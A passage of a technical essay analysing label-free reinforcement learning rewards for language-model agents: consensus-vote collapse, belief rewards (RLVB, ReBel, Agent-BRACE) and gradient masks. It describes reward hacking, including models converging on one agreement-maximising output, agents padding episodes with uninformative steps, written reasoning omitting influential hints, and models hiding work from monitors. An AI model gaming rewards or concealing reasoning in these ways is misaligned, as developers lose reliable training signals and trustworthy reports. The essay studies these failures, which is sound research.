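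A majority vote can pick the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Six answers are correct, and the other ten are split among different mistakes, none of which appears more than three times. The correct answer wins the vote with 37.5% of the sample, and every answer gets the same reward it would have got from an answer key.

Some rewards can be correct even when the vote picks a wrong answer. If five of 16 answers share one mistake, three are correct and eight are scattered among other wrong answers, the shared mistake wins. The five answers that share it wrongly get 1 and the three correct ones wrongly get 0, but the eight scattered answers correctly get 0. Training on this question makes the shared mistake more common, even though half the rewards are correct. The number of questions the model gets right by vote matters more than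 the share of correct rewards.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on the true answers to mathematics problems with models trained on majority votes. Like majority voting, the paper's method, CoVo, uses no answer key. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on true answers (GRPO) | Trained on majority votes | CoVo |
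|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 67.4% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

The three kinds of training produced accuracies less than one point apart, which is within the sampling error of about two points for a 500-question test at these levels. So an answer key added little in these runs, which went through the training problems once.

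An experiment by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, may help explain why mistaken votes do so little damage. They trained models on answer keys after replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistake, which is the kind of label a mistaken majority vote produces. With up to 30% of labels wrong, test accuracy stayed close to normal in most settings. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% of labels wrong.

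A plausible reason is that correct answers have more in common than mistakes do. The same sound method earns reward on many questions, whereas each wrong label rewards a different error, so the update averaged over many questions would favour the sound method. This explanation depends on the mistakes having no common rule that is easy to learn. If the same mistake could earn reward on every question, training could favour that mistake instead.

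### How agreement collapses

Zhang and colleagues argue that training on majority votes must eventually make a model certain of whichever answer it favoured at the start, whether or not that answer is correct. Their proposition is that, for a single question, the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1 if that answer always wins the vote.

Their proof has a gap, though it is easy to repair. They show that the probability keeps rising and can't exceed 1, and conclude that it must reach 1. But a quantity can keep rising and still level off below its limit, as in the sequence 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, which never passes 0.6. What closes the gap is the speed of the rise. In the simplified setting that Zhang and colleagues use, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the probability p of the favoured answer grows at a rate of at least

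p² × (1 − p)²

This is positive until p reaches 1, so p can't settle anywhere lower.

The result is limited by its assumption that the most likely answer always wins the vote. In a vote of 16, an answer with a probability of 0.35 will often beat one with a probability of 0.40, so early luck could decide which of them takes over.

The proposition also assumes a very weak penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the favoured answer's original odds by e^(1/β). If β were 0.5, a favoured answer with an original probability of 40% would rise to about 83%. But Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.0001 in their experiments, which makes the best policy practically certain to give the favoured answer.

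Becoming certain improves accuracy if the model's favoured answer is correct on most questions, because the model stops making its less common mistakes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that all rewards that a model generates from its own outputs sharpen the preferences it already has. This helps when the model's confidence correlates with correctness and does great damage when it doesn't. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell under every such method. The collapse came at different times for different methods, and its timing depended more on the model's starting ability than on engineering choices.

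The damage can also take time to appear in other experiments. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already reported reward hacking and collapse after prolonged training on majority votes. Rahman and colleagues trained several models on 1,024 problems each. When they used majority votes on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output that maximised agreement. Only the model with extra training in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, benefited from majority voting.

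These results conflict with the table above in one case. Zhang and colleagues found that majority votes raised Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 by four points, while Rahman and colleagues found that the same model's accuracy stayed flat or fell. The two groups used different problems and trained for different lengths of time. Rahman and colleagues also left out problems that a model solved in all or none of 16 attempts, which removed the easiest votes. Neither result shows that majority votes always help or always harm this model.

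### From a favourite answer to one answer for everything

The proposition treats each question separately, so it predicts that the model will settle on its favourite answer to each one. It doesn't explain why a model would converge on a single output for all of them. For a model to answer "0" to every mathematics problem, training on one problem has to affect its answers to others.

Zhang and colleagues use that example to show how a majority vote can fail. If all 16 answers are "0", they agree and all get full reward, whatever the question was. Correct answers can also agree fully, but the model has to work out the answer reliably each time.

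One route to this outcome starts with the hardest questions. Suppose that on one of them, 13 of the model's 16 attempts give 13 different numbers and the other three give "0". Then "0" wins the vote. Training makes "0" more likely on that question, and on similar ones too, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. "0" may then win votes that it would have lost before. This account fits the Qwen2.5-3B run, but that doesn't prove the collapse happened this way.

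It would also explain why fixed errors in an answer key did less damage. Qwen models learned science with 70% of the labels wrong, but those labels stayed the same throughout training and rewarded a different mistake on each question. Under a majority vote, the labels move with the model. As soon as one output wins on enough questions, the errors share a common rule that is very easy to learn. (The comparison is only suggestive, since the Qwen models that tolerated wrong labels weren't necessarily the one that collapsed.)

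He and colleagues found that training on a small dataset can avoid collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences are wrong. This fits the same account. With only a few questions, a model can quickly settle on a separate answer to each. All 16 answers to a question then agree, so every advantage is zero and the updates stop before the model learns to give every question the same answer.

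Collapse can also take other forms, depending on how the reward measures agreement or confidence. Some of the rewards that He and colleagues list use the model's confidence in its own text, and their formulas point to different shortcuts:

- One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each score 0.35, and a hundred score about 0.00003, so very short answers have a large advantage.
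- Another takes the average log probability per token. This removes the advantage of short answers, but a model can raise the average by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions for the next token are from treating every token as equally likely. It pays the model for being sure of the next token, whatever the token is. Rahman and colleagues found that performance collapsed in every setting where they used this reward.

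CoVo tries to prevent shortcuts by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. At each stage of the reasoning, it calculates which of the sampled answers the model gives the highest probability. An attempt scores well if its eventual answer ranks first at most stages and the top-ranked answer doesn't change late in the reasoning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the eventual answer ranked first at 82% of stages when it was correct and 24% when it was incorrect. This large difference shows that the reasoning carries useful information before training.

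Training could still erase the difference. A model that has settled on "0" before it starts to reason favours "0" at every stage, so it gets the highest possible consistency score. CoVo adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning, which works against this. Zhang and colleagues found that CoVo's rewards stayed accurate for longer than majority votes did, but their runs were short, and the check still compares the model's outputs only with each other.

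### What carries over to belief rewards

Consensus rewards are an extreme case because nothing outside the model affects the score. Some of the conditions behind collapse should still matter for belief rewards, but the evidence for them varies widely.

| Condition | Evidence from consensus rewards | Evidence from belief rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The extra reward has a large weight | None: agreement is usually the only reward | Formulas only, and no agent has been seen to linger |
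| Training lasts a long time | Strong: several groups saw early gains and later collapse | Almost none, because the runs were short |
| The model starts with low accuracy | Strong: it affects whether and when collapse comes | Weak, and partly against |
| One output earns reward everywhere | Moderate: one model converged on a single output, but the cause is an inference | Moderate: VAGEN's agents learned generic statements |
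| Little outside evidence reaches the score | Moderate: external rewards look more stable in early tests | Indirect |

The most obvious gap is the length of training. Tang and colleagues trained ReBel for 100 iterations, while Qwen2.5-3B was still ahead of its starting point for much of its first 500 steps. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the amount of data per update differ. But a short run that ends well is weak evidence that a long one will. An easy way to find out more would be to extend a run well past the point where task success levels off and read the agent's beliefs as it continues.

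Starting accuracy probably matters less when a check uses outside evidence. Rahman and colleagues got majority voting to work for a Llama model that had previously failed, but only after training it on 43,500 solutions that included the full reasoning. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help. Training on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit but couldn't replace the full reasoning.

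ReBel also began with example episodes, and its model could barely do the task after them but went on to learn it well. When observations can contradict a report, the reward can favor accurate reports even if the model isn't mostly right to begin with. Low accuracy can still cause problems when every attempt fails, because ReBel's step advantage then depends only on belief scores.

The problem that carries over most directly is that one output can earn reward everywhere. This can happen under any check that some fixed wording satisfies in most situations, not only under a consensus reward. "I will be closer to the garbage" comes close to being such wording under VAGEN's judge, and denying nearly every claim comes close under ReBel's check. RLVB's posterior check is much harder to satisfy this way, because a fixed list of cups is wrong after most pairs of lifts. A developer can look for such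 an output before training by scoring each report against a different episode from the one it describes. If many reports still pass, the check is rewarding something that doesn't depend on the evidence.

Outside evidence is the main reason to expect belief rewards to hold up better than majority votes. He and colleagues tested a reward based on the fact that some answers are easier to verify than to produce. Performance kept improving without the collapse they saw when models were rewarded for confidence or agreement, though they call the evidence preliminary.

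But even when a check uses observations, its score may reflect little evidence. An agent trained with ReBel can choose actions that test only what it already knows, and a judge can accept statements that would be true in almost any situation. As either becomes more common, the score depends less on the hidden state and more on what the agent tends to do and write. A belief reward could then behave like a consensus reward, even though its formula hasn't changed.

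## Whether the agent acts on what it states

An agent's accurate report can be a poor predictor of what it will do. In the cup task, an agent can earn the full belief reward for writing "2 or 4" even if it then answers "4" without lifting another cup. Someone who read that line might wrongly expect the agent to keep looking.

If an agent's actions don't depend on its reports, developers can't judge a belief reward by task success, because better reports won't raise the success rate and a higher rate isn't evidence of better reports. Researchers measured task success for RLVB, ReBel and Agent-BRACE, but compared the reports with an exact posterior only for RLVB.

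### Answering while several answers remain

Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B) on seven kinds of puzzle, including the cups. They tested the models on three benchmarks:

- HiddenGames consists of 756 new games of the same seven kinds.
- Pro-Worlds shows the agent a large picture through a small window. The agent can move the window up to 35 times before it picks one of eight or ten answers. None of the models trained on these games.
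- RoboQuest consists of ten tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing. The models didn't train on these either, and nobody can compute an exact posterior for them.

They then replayed every test episode and calculated the posterior at each turn. They counted the evidence as sufficient once the most probable answer's posterior reached 0.95 or, in RoboQuest, once the agent had met all of the task's evidence requirements.

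On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent named several answers in its own line, untrained models still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. After RLVB training, they did so 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. The 95% intervals before and after training didn't overlap in any of the nine settings.

The models answered early even though the prompts already told them to answer only once the evidence identified the answer. The test program refused the first answer in each episode and reminded the agent to check its evidence. On the tabletop puzzles (cups, lamps and sliding blocks), untrained models went back to gathering evidence in only 2% to 17% of these cases and otherwise repeated their answer. The reminder raised their accuracy by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest, but changed it by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks.

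The models erred by stopping too soon, and they rarely named one answer and then gave another. When the line named a single answer and the model answered, it gave that answer at least 96% of the time, both before and after training.

### Whether the line drives the decision

The closer match between line and action after training doesn't prove that the line causes the action. In each turn, the agent first reasons, then writes its line, then acts. It might decide to keep looking while it reasons, and that decision might lead it both to write a line with several cups and to lift another cup. If so, the agent might act the same way even if the line were deleted.

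Sin and colleagues did separate two ways in which early answers could become rarer. The agent might write single-answer lines less often, or it might answer less often after a given kind of line:

early-answer rate = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₂

Here s is the share of turns on which the line names one answer, a₁ is how often the agent answers after such a line, and a₂ is how often it answers after a line that names several. Combining the untrained model's s with the trained model's a₁ and a₂, and the reverse, gives an estimate of how much of the drop came from the change in s and how much from the change in a₁ and a₂. The change in a₁ and a₂ accounts for 53% to 83% of the drop on the tabletop puzzles, about four-fifths on RoboQuest and nearly all of it on Pro-Worlds.

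So training mostly changed what the agent did after a given kind of line, but the same pattern could appear if shared reasoning produced both the line and the action. A more direct test would replace "2 or 4" with "4" just before the agent acts, change nothing else, and check whether the agent answers.

The agent may also fit its stated beliefs to its actions. On the tabletop puzzles, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B still named several answers on 46% of the turns where the evidence was already sufficient. The model may have misread the images. But RLVB's update reinforces the whole turn, and lifting an unnecessary cup is penalized very little, so training could also reinforce the unjustified doubt stated alongside it.

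### More correct answers, fewer exact lines

RLVB's main reward depends only on the action, not the belief line, so its results show whether success and accurate reports rise together. A belief line is exact if it lists all the answers that the evidence still allows and no others. The table gives percentages before and after training, where "before" means the untrained model with a belief line.

| Model | Benchmark | Exact lines before | Exact lines after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
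|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | HiddenGames | 47.8 | 60.3 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Pro-Worlds | 82.4 | 75.0 | 23.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | HiddenGames | 46.8 | 41.0 | 24.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Pro-Worlds | 77.1 | 69.3 | 18.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HiddenGames | 48.4 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Pro-Worlds | 75.7 | 70.8 | 20.5 | 29.9 |

Accuracy rose in all six rows, while exact lines became less common in five. In the other row, the improvement came from a drop in lines that the program couldn't read, from 29.5% of turns to 1.3%.

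Comparing these percentages is somewhat unfair to the trained agents, because they work for longer and so write many of their lines in late states that untrained models rarely reach. Sin and colleagues also compared lines written in the same game with the same number of answers left, using only states where several answers remained. The trained agents' lines were exact more often in all nine of these comparisons. For Qwen3-VL-4B on the tabletop puzzles, the share of exact lines rose from 46% to 85%. Training on actions therefore seems to have made the lines more cautious early on, but not more reliable over whole episodes.

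The extra correct answers came from waiting. Over the five HiddenGames tasks that end with an answer, the trained agents gained 18.1 points on untrained models that wrote no belief line. Answering with more evidence contributed 26.7 points, and lower accuracy at the same level of evidence took away 8.5. (The figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

An agent that follows its line also answers wrongly when the line is wrong. On the tabletop puzzles, when the two trained Qwen3-VL models named a single answer after four or more steps, that answer was correct 36% to 39% of the time. Across all benchmarks, the share of episodes with a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% to 10–15%.

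### Rewarding the line

Sin and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3-VL-4B with the optional belief term, which scores the written line. In each phase, they trained on a fixed number of histories and sampled several possible turns from each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Histories per phase | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
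| Belief term only | 200 | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Action term only | 200 | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Both terms | 200 | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Action term only | 800 | 36.2 | 28.7 | 61.2 |

Rewarding only the belief line left accuracy unchanged on HiddenGames and lowered it by 14.3 points on RoboQuest. This may be because the belief term doesn't depend on whether the agent acts on the belief it states. In the cup task, an agent that writes "2 or 4" gets −0.07 from the belief term whether it then lifts cup 2 or answers "4". The update reinforces the whole turn, so it reinforces the guess as much as the lift.

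This run has two weaknesses as evidence. It removed both the action term and the rule that stops the update from reinforcing poor actions, so the agent lost two sources of guidance at once. The comparison of line accuracy also covers only runs that included the action term, so it doesn't show whether this agent learned to write exact lines and ignored them or never learned to write them.

Comparing both terms with the action term alone is more informative. At 200 histories per phase, adding the belief term, which rewards accurate reports, raised the share of exact lines from 39% to 57% on HiddenGames and from 60% to 82% on Pro-Worlds. But the agent solved no more tasks. Its task accuracy changed by −9.7 points on RoboQuest and by +0.6 and −2.2 points on the other two benchmarks. Results from repeated training runs of Qwen3.5-4B with slightly different settings differed by up to 4 points,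 so only the drop on RoboQuest clearly exceeds that variation.

The run with 800 histories is a poor comparison for judging the effect of the belief term. Its lines were exact on 41% and 69% of turns, and comparing those figures with 57% and 82% would mix the effect of the belief term with the effect of four times as much data.

The belief term also made the agent more likely to answer when its line named a single answer. On HiddenGames, the agent trained with both terms answered on 98% of such turns when the evidence allowed only one answer, and on 95% when it still allowed several. The agent trained on actions alone, with the same amount of data, answered on 83% and 44%. This second agent seemed to hold back when the evidence allowed other answers too, as if it had information about the evidence that it hadn't put in the line.

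The mix of puzzles may explain this just as well. On the tabletop puzzles alone, the three main RLVB models answered after 78.5% of single-answer lines when the evidence was insufficient and after 78.6% when it was sufficient. The wider gap on HiddenGames could come from puzzles such as Minesweeper, where the evidence rarely becomes sufficient and the trained agents seldom answer.

### Looking busy

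An agent can state that several answers remain, rightly keep working, and still gather no evidence. Sin and colleagues saw this in training, where Qwen3.5-4B learned to delay its answer with uninformative steps, such as turning on the spot in a game about searching rooms for a key. In most tasks, such a step loses only 0.2 on the reward's logarithmic scale, and the rule against poor actions allows any action within 3.0 of the best one.

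This shortcut exploits the reward for actions, not a reward for beliefs. It still shows that agents find uninformative actions when a reward doesn't penalize them. For ReBel, that conclusion follows only from the formulas.

A further run used a reward changed in three ways, including a larger deduction for useless steps. The share of steps that added evidence rose from 21.2% to 28.0% on HiddenGames but hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. Accuracy changed by +1.6, −0.2 and +2.9 points across the three benchmarks, and only the 2.9-point gain, on RoboQuest, was statistically significant.

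Acting on doubt can also be the wrong policy when no further step will help, because an agent does better to guess than to run out of time. The trained agents left 19% of HiddenGames episodes unanswered, almost all of them games of Minesweeper, compared with 7% for untrained models.

### Five tasks out of 128

ReBel's reward does score the written belief, but its effect on success is hard to distinguish from chance. Tang and colleagues tested each version of their method on only 128 ALFWorld tasks, so the percentages match whole numbers of tasks:

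| Version | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, after training on expert episodes | 60.9% | 78 |
| With the belief format | 78.1% | 100 |
| With comparison of steps that share a belief | 93.0% | 119 |
| With the belief reward | 96.9% | 124 |

With the belief reward added, the full system solved 124 tasks, five more than the previous version. The evidence for the reward is strongest if the full system solved all 119 tasks that the previous version solved, plus five others. Even then, if the reward made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as five to nothing, in either direction, would occur one time in sixteen.

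The gain is also smaller than the 4.1-point standard deviation between runs of the full method. In the main experiment, the full method averaged 93.2%, almost the same as the 93.0% in the table for the version without a belief reward. The belief reward could still add a few points, but these results are not enough to establish that.

They also do not show whether the beliefs became more accurate. Tang and colleagues report no measurements of belief drift, the mismatch between the agent's beliefs and the world, but they prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected drift stays below a limit. This limit is inversely proportional to the share of claims that observations can test, so reducing that share to a tenth makes the limit ten times as high. The guarantee is therefore weakest when observations can test only a small share of the agent's claims.

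The ReBel paper also reports that few training steps had a belief that no other step shared, and takes this as a sign of coherent beliefs. But vague beliefs also recur easily. If an agent wrote "any cup" at every step, all its steps would share the same belief.

### When the belief is the agent's memory

Agent-BRACE links belief and action more strongly, because its policy model sees only the goal, the current belief and the latest observation. Singh and colleagues used two language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. They trained the agent on text adventures called Quest and tested it on 200 new Quest games and on 200 games each of two other kinds, Treasure and Cooking.

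The results suggest that the policy does use the beliefs. Keeping the belief model fixed and training only the policy lowered average success by 21.5 points with the smaller model and 22.6 with the larger. Replacing the labelled claims with a plain summary lowered it by 33.4 and 34.0 points. Reducing the seven certainty labels to two lowered it by 4.5 and 14.0 points, so the labels probably affect what the policy does. Each change also altered how the belief model and the policy trained together, so it is hard to attribute the whole loss to the content of the beliefs.

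The evidence for rewarding accurate beliefs is less consistent. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and belief rewards | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, all rewards | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, task success only | 78.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, all rewards | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, without state tracking and state correctness | 72.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
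| Qwen3-4B, task success only | 59.5 | 64.5 | 58.5 | 60.8 |

Removing every reward except the one for task success lowered the smaller model's success rate by 1.5 points (nine of 600 games) and the larger model's by 18.5 points (111 games). Singh and colleagues take the larger drop as confirmation that rewards tied to the environment's state are essential. But this test also removed the rewards for correct formatting and for a spread of certainty labels, neither of which involves comparing a claim with the world.

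The larger model lost only 4 points when the two rewards that use a judge were removed, and another 14.5 when the formatting and label rewards were removed too. Without the judged rewards, success rose by 13 points on Cooking but fell by 16 on Quest and 9 on Treasure. Rewarding accurate beliefs may have helped with the games the agent trained on and made it less adaptable elsewhere, but the table doesn't report variation between training runs, which would help to rule out chance.

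Singh and colleagues measured how well the certainty labels matched the truth. The Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode but stayed worse than the chance level of 0.25. The language model that judged which claims were true had also scored beliefs during training. If the belief model had learned to write false claims that this judge rates as true, the measurement would count them as true.

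The score may also have improved because the agent changed how often it used each label. The share of claims labelled "confirmed" grew from 21% to 52% over an episode. At least 95% of these claims were true, so their average error was at most about 0.05. Claims labelled "unknown" had an average error between 0.54 and 0.68, because the conversion gives them a probability of zero. If the extra "confirmed" claims had all replaced "unknown" ones, the score would have fallen by at least 0.15, more than the observed 0.12. The labels evidently change as the agent sees more, but the falling score doesn't show that any particular label became more accurate.

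### Written reasoning and final answers

Research on written reasoning has found a similar gap. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Controlling the hint let the researchers show that it had affected the answer. The comparison of RLVB's lines and actions lacks this kind of evidence.

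In the hint experiments, the written text left out something that influenced the answer, whereas in the cup task, the untrained agent writes down the relevant uncertainty but ignores it when acting.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was too hard to complete without written reasoning. A belief that serves as an agent's only memory may likewise be harder to leave uninformative, because the agent needs it to complete the task. But multi-turn training can weaken the connection between what an agent writes and the evidence. Sin and colleagues cite *RAGEN-2* (2026) as reporting agents that fall back on fixed patterns regardless of the evidence.

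### What success can show

How much task success reveals about a report depends on what else the agent can see. Suppose an agent in the cup task may lift three cups before it has to answer. Three agents show the difference:

| Report | What the agent sees when it acts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Names the cups that remain | The report and the latest lift | 100% |
| Always "any cup" | The report and the latest lift | 78% |
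| Always "any cup" | Its full history | 100% |

The second agent knows only that the cylinder isn't under the cup it has just lifted, so it sometimes lifts a cup it has already checked. It misses the cylinder on the first lift with probability ¾. It then misses with probability ⅔ on each of the next two lifts and on its final guess:

success = 1 − ¾ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.78

RLVB's agents, like the third agent, see every earlier action and observation, so their success is almost no evidence about their reports. Agent-BRACE's policy is like the first two agents, so its success is evidence that the beliefs contain facts from earlier turns. ReBel is close to Agent-BRACE, since its prompt leaves out earlier observations.

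Even then, success is evidence only that the agent tracks facts that affect its choices. ReBel's kitchen agent had to keep track of the mug, and did, but it could finish the task even with wrong predictions about the coffee machine.

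## Masks on the check, the gradient and the policy's input

A "mask" can separate parts of an agent's training in three ways, each of which blocks a different kind of report that could pass the check without tracking the world. A mask on the check leaves some claims out of the belief score. A mask on the gradient limits which of the agent's words a reward can change. A mask on the policy's input hides the history from the policy, so it has to choose the action based on the stated belief.

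### Claims that nobody can test yet

ReBel's observability mask protects honest claims about things out of view. Suppose the agent rightly believes that the mug is in cabinet 5 but goes to the sink first. A check without a mask might count this claim as wrong because the description of the sink doesn't mention the mug. The agent would then score best by reporting only what it was about to see. The mask leaves the claim about cabinet 5 out of that step's score, so the agent isn't penalized for including it.

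ReBel keeps such claims in a buffer, each with the step at which the agent made it:

(claim k, step t′) is pending at step t if the agent marked k true at t′ and no observation since then could test it

When an observation settles the claim, the result counts towards step t′. An agent that says for ten steps that the mug is in cabinet 5, and then opens the cabinet, gets ten results at once. This suits a game where only the agent moves things. In a house with other people, somebody could move the mug before the agent arrives, and claims that were true when the agent wrote them would fail.

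Under the formula in the main text, the buffer holds only claims that the agent marked true, but the appendix and the project page by Tang and colleagues describe a buffer for any claim that must wait for evidence. With the formula, if the agent wrongly denies for ten steps that the mug is in cabinet 5 and then opens the cabinet, only the last denial counts against it, and none do if it never opens the cabinet.

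Tang and colleagues don't specify how a late result enters the score, and that determines whether this makes denial attractive. Suppose three other claims at the same step passed immediately, and the agent assigns a 60% probability to the mug being in cabinet 5.

- If the late result joins the step's average, marking the claim true gives an expected score of (3 + 0.6) ÷ 4, or 0.9. Denying it leaves the score at 1, so the agent does best to deny something it thinks is probably true.
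- If the late result adds a separate payment, marking the claim true earns another 0.6 on average, and a false claim costs nothing. The agent then does best to say that the mug is in every place it isn't about to look.

ReBel's prompt has separate fields for confirmed and unconfirmed attributes, so the agent can express doubt. A reader can therefore distinguish doubt from denial in the text, but the main formula gives both the same score.

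ReBel's two treatments of a step with nothing to test, giving it no score or a score of zero, may have the same effect in training, because ReBel adds up rewards over an episode and omitting a term is the same as adding zero. Suppose one action leads to a room where the agent passes three of four tests, and another leads to an empty corridor. With a belief weight of w, the corridor earns 0.75w less, even though the agent made no mistake there. To make the corridor neutral, the code would have to fill in a typical score, such as the average for steps with the same belief. Otherwise the agent has a reason to prefer actions that test something, and the easiest tests are of things already in view.

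### A bound that depends on timely tests

Tang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that ReBel keeps belief drift under control. They define drift as a weighted sum of the errors in the agent's claims, and κ as the share of claims that the next observation can test. Their result says that, on average,

drift at the next step ≤ (1 − ακ) × drift now + c₁ × (1 − consistency reward) + c₂ × (ρ + Δ)

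Here α, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants whose values the paper doesn't give. ρ is the chance that a pending claim waits too long for a test, and Δ is the most that drift can grow during the wait. If drift settles at some level, the same level appears on both sides, and solving for it gives

long-run drift ≤ [c₁ × average inconsistency + c₂ × (ρ + Δ)] ÷ (α × κ)

The result assumes that κ stays above some minimum and that most tests arrive on time, but both depend on what the agent does. The agent lowers κ if it chooses actions whose results bear on few of its claims, and it raises ρ if it avoids the places it has made claims about. Either change raises the limit, even if the agent passes every test it takes.

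The result can also fail when both assumptions hold as written. Suppose there are ten places, each with a claim that the mug is there, weighted 0.1. The agent stands at an empty countertop, denies all ten claims and repeats "look". Only the countertop claim is testable at each step, so κ is 0.1. The denial of that claim passes every time, so the inconsistency is zero. The buffer in the main text holds only claims marked true, so nothing is pending, and ρ and Δ are also zero. The formula therefore gives a long-run drift of zero. But the mug is in one of the other nine places, so one denial is false, and drift stays at 0.1 while the agent keeps looking at the countertop.

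Storing denials in the buffer would fix this case. The false denial would stay there and never be tested, ρ would be 1, and the formula would no longer imply that drift disappears. The proof would still have a gap, because it compares the agent's claims with the evidence at a single step and doesn't show why the next report should keep what the last one got right. An agent that wrote a perfect report and then a false one would violate the inequality, so the result also needs the assumption that the agent carries confirmed claims forward.

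A stronger guarantee would require someone other than the agent to choose the tests. In a simulator, a developer could look under a random cup after each report and score the report against what was there, without showing the agent the result. The agent could then no longer avoid a test by staying where it was. This requires access to the simulator's records, which ReBel does not need.

The mask takes little compute to run, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that images or continuous control would need a different belief format from the one they designed for ALFWorld.

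### Which words a reward changes

In ReBel, a single advantage trains everything the agent writes in a turn. The chain rule splits the update into three parts:

update = A × (push towards b + push towards z + push towards a)

A is the total advantage, and each push is the change to the model's weights that makes the belief (b), the reasoning (z) or the action (a) more likely. The belief reward therefore trains the action as well, and the task reward trains the belief. Tang and colleagues intend this, because they want the reward to reach every part of the decision. A mask on the gradient would separate the two rewards:

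update = A_belief × push towards b + A_task × (push towards z + push towards a)

Suppose that in the cup task an accurate report has a belief advantage of +1 and an inaccurate one has −1. Suppose also that, as in the group of 16 attempts described earlier, a successful episode has a task advantage of +0.58 and a failed one has −1.73.

| Turn after two lifts | Belief advantage | Task advantage | Sum, if all the words share it |
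|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "2 or 4", then guesses wrongly | +1 | −1.73 | −0.73 |
| Writes "4", then lifts another cup and later succeeds | −1 | +0.58 | −0.42 |

When all the words share the sum of the belief and task advantages, training discourages the accurate report along with the bad guess, and the sensible lift along with the unfounded report. A gradient mask applies the belief advantage only to the report and the task advantage only to the action, so training encourages the accurate report and the sensible lift and discourages only the bad guess and the unfounded report.

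The mask also removes the direct reward for uninformative actions, as long as the task advantage leaves out later belief scores. When every attempt at a task fails, ReBel's belief scores alone can give "look" a higher advantage than opening a cabinet. With separate advantages, both actions would have an advantage of zero.

ReBel's format would weaken this separation. Its belief block contains the agent's next subgoal and a prediction about what a planned action will reveal, so a reward confined to the block would still train the plan. The prediction is easy to get right if the plan is to look around again, so the reward would favor that plan, and the action will usually follow it. A developer could avoid this by moving the plan out of the scored block. Checking the report against the posterior would also work, because that score doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

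Sin and colleagues compare RLVB with a judged system that divides the rewards in this way. A judge rewards the belief at every turn, while the decision to continue or answer earns its reward only from the episode's outcome. (A full gradient mask would also confine each reward to its own words.) The system gave between 56% and 83% of its answers before the evidence was sufficient, compared with 76% to 87% for untrained models and 44% to 46% for RLVB. A lucky guess still earned the full outcome reward, so dividing the rewards gave the agent little reason to stop guessing.

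That comparison doesn't show whether the judged reports tracked the evidence. The agent wrote them as free text that a program couldn't read as a set of answers, so Sin and colleagues didn't measure how often they were exact. Training with the judge and the extra value network also required more compute. For one model, a run took 120 GPU-hours and about 12,600 calls to the judge, compared with 74 GPU-hours and no judge calls for RLVB.

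Agent-BRACE separates the rewards more completely, because the report and the action come from two models with separate weights. The belief model's advantage compares the reward for one report with the rewards in other attempts at the same task. It leaves out later scores, so the belief model gains nothing directly from making later tests easier. This is a useful side effect of a simpler calculation that Singh and colleagues chose to save computation.

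Masking the gradient does not discourage generic reports and may encourage them. When the belief and the action share an advantage, a useless report that leads to failure earns less reward. If the belief's words are trained on the check alone, the failure no longer reduces the report's reward. Singh and colleagues partly avoid this by including task success in the belief model's reward.

OpenAI's confession training, from December 2025, applies the same principle to a model's reports about its own behavior. The model answers a request, then reports separately on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report for honesty separately from the answer, so the model can admit to a shortcut without lowering its reward for the answer.

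The rewards can be separated more cleanly for a confession than for a belief, because a confession comes after the answer and can't influence it, whereas an agent writes its belief first and then reads it when choosing an action. A confession also concerns conduct that the developer can often inspect in the transcript, while a belief concerns things the agent may not have seen. In both cases, though, the reward depends on how well the grader judges. Keeping the rewards apart won't help if a vague confession scores as well as a full one.

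### Acting on the report alone

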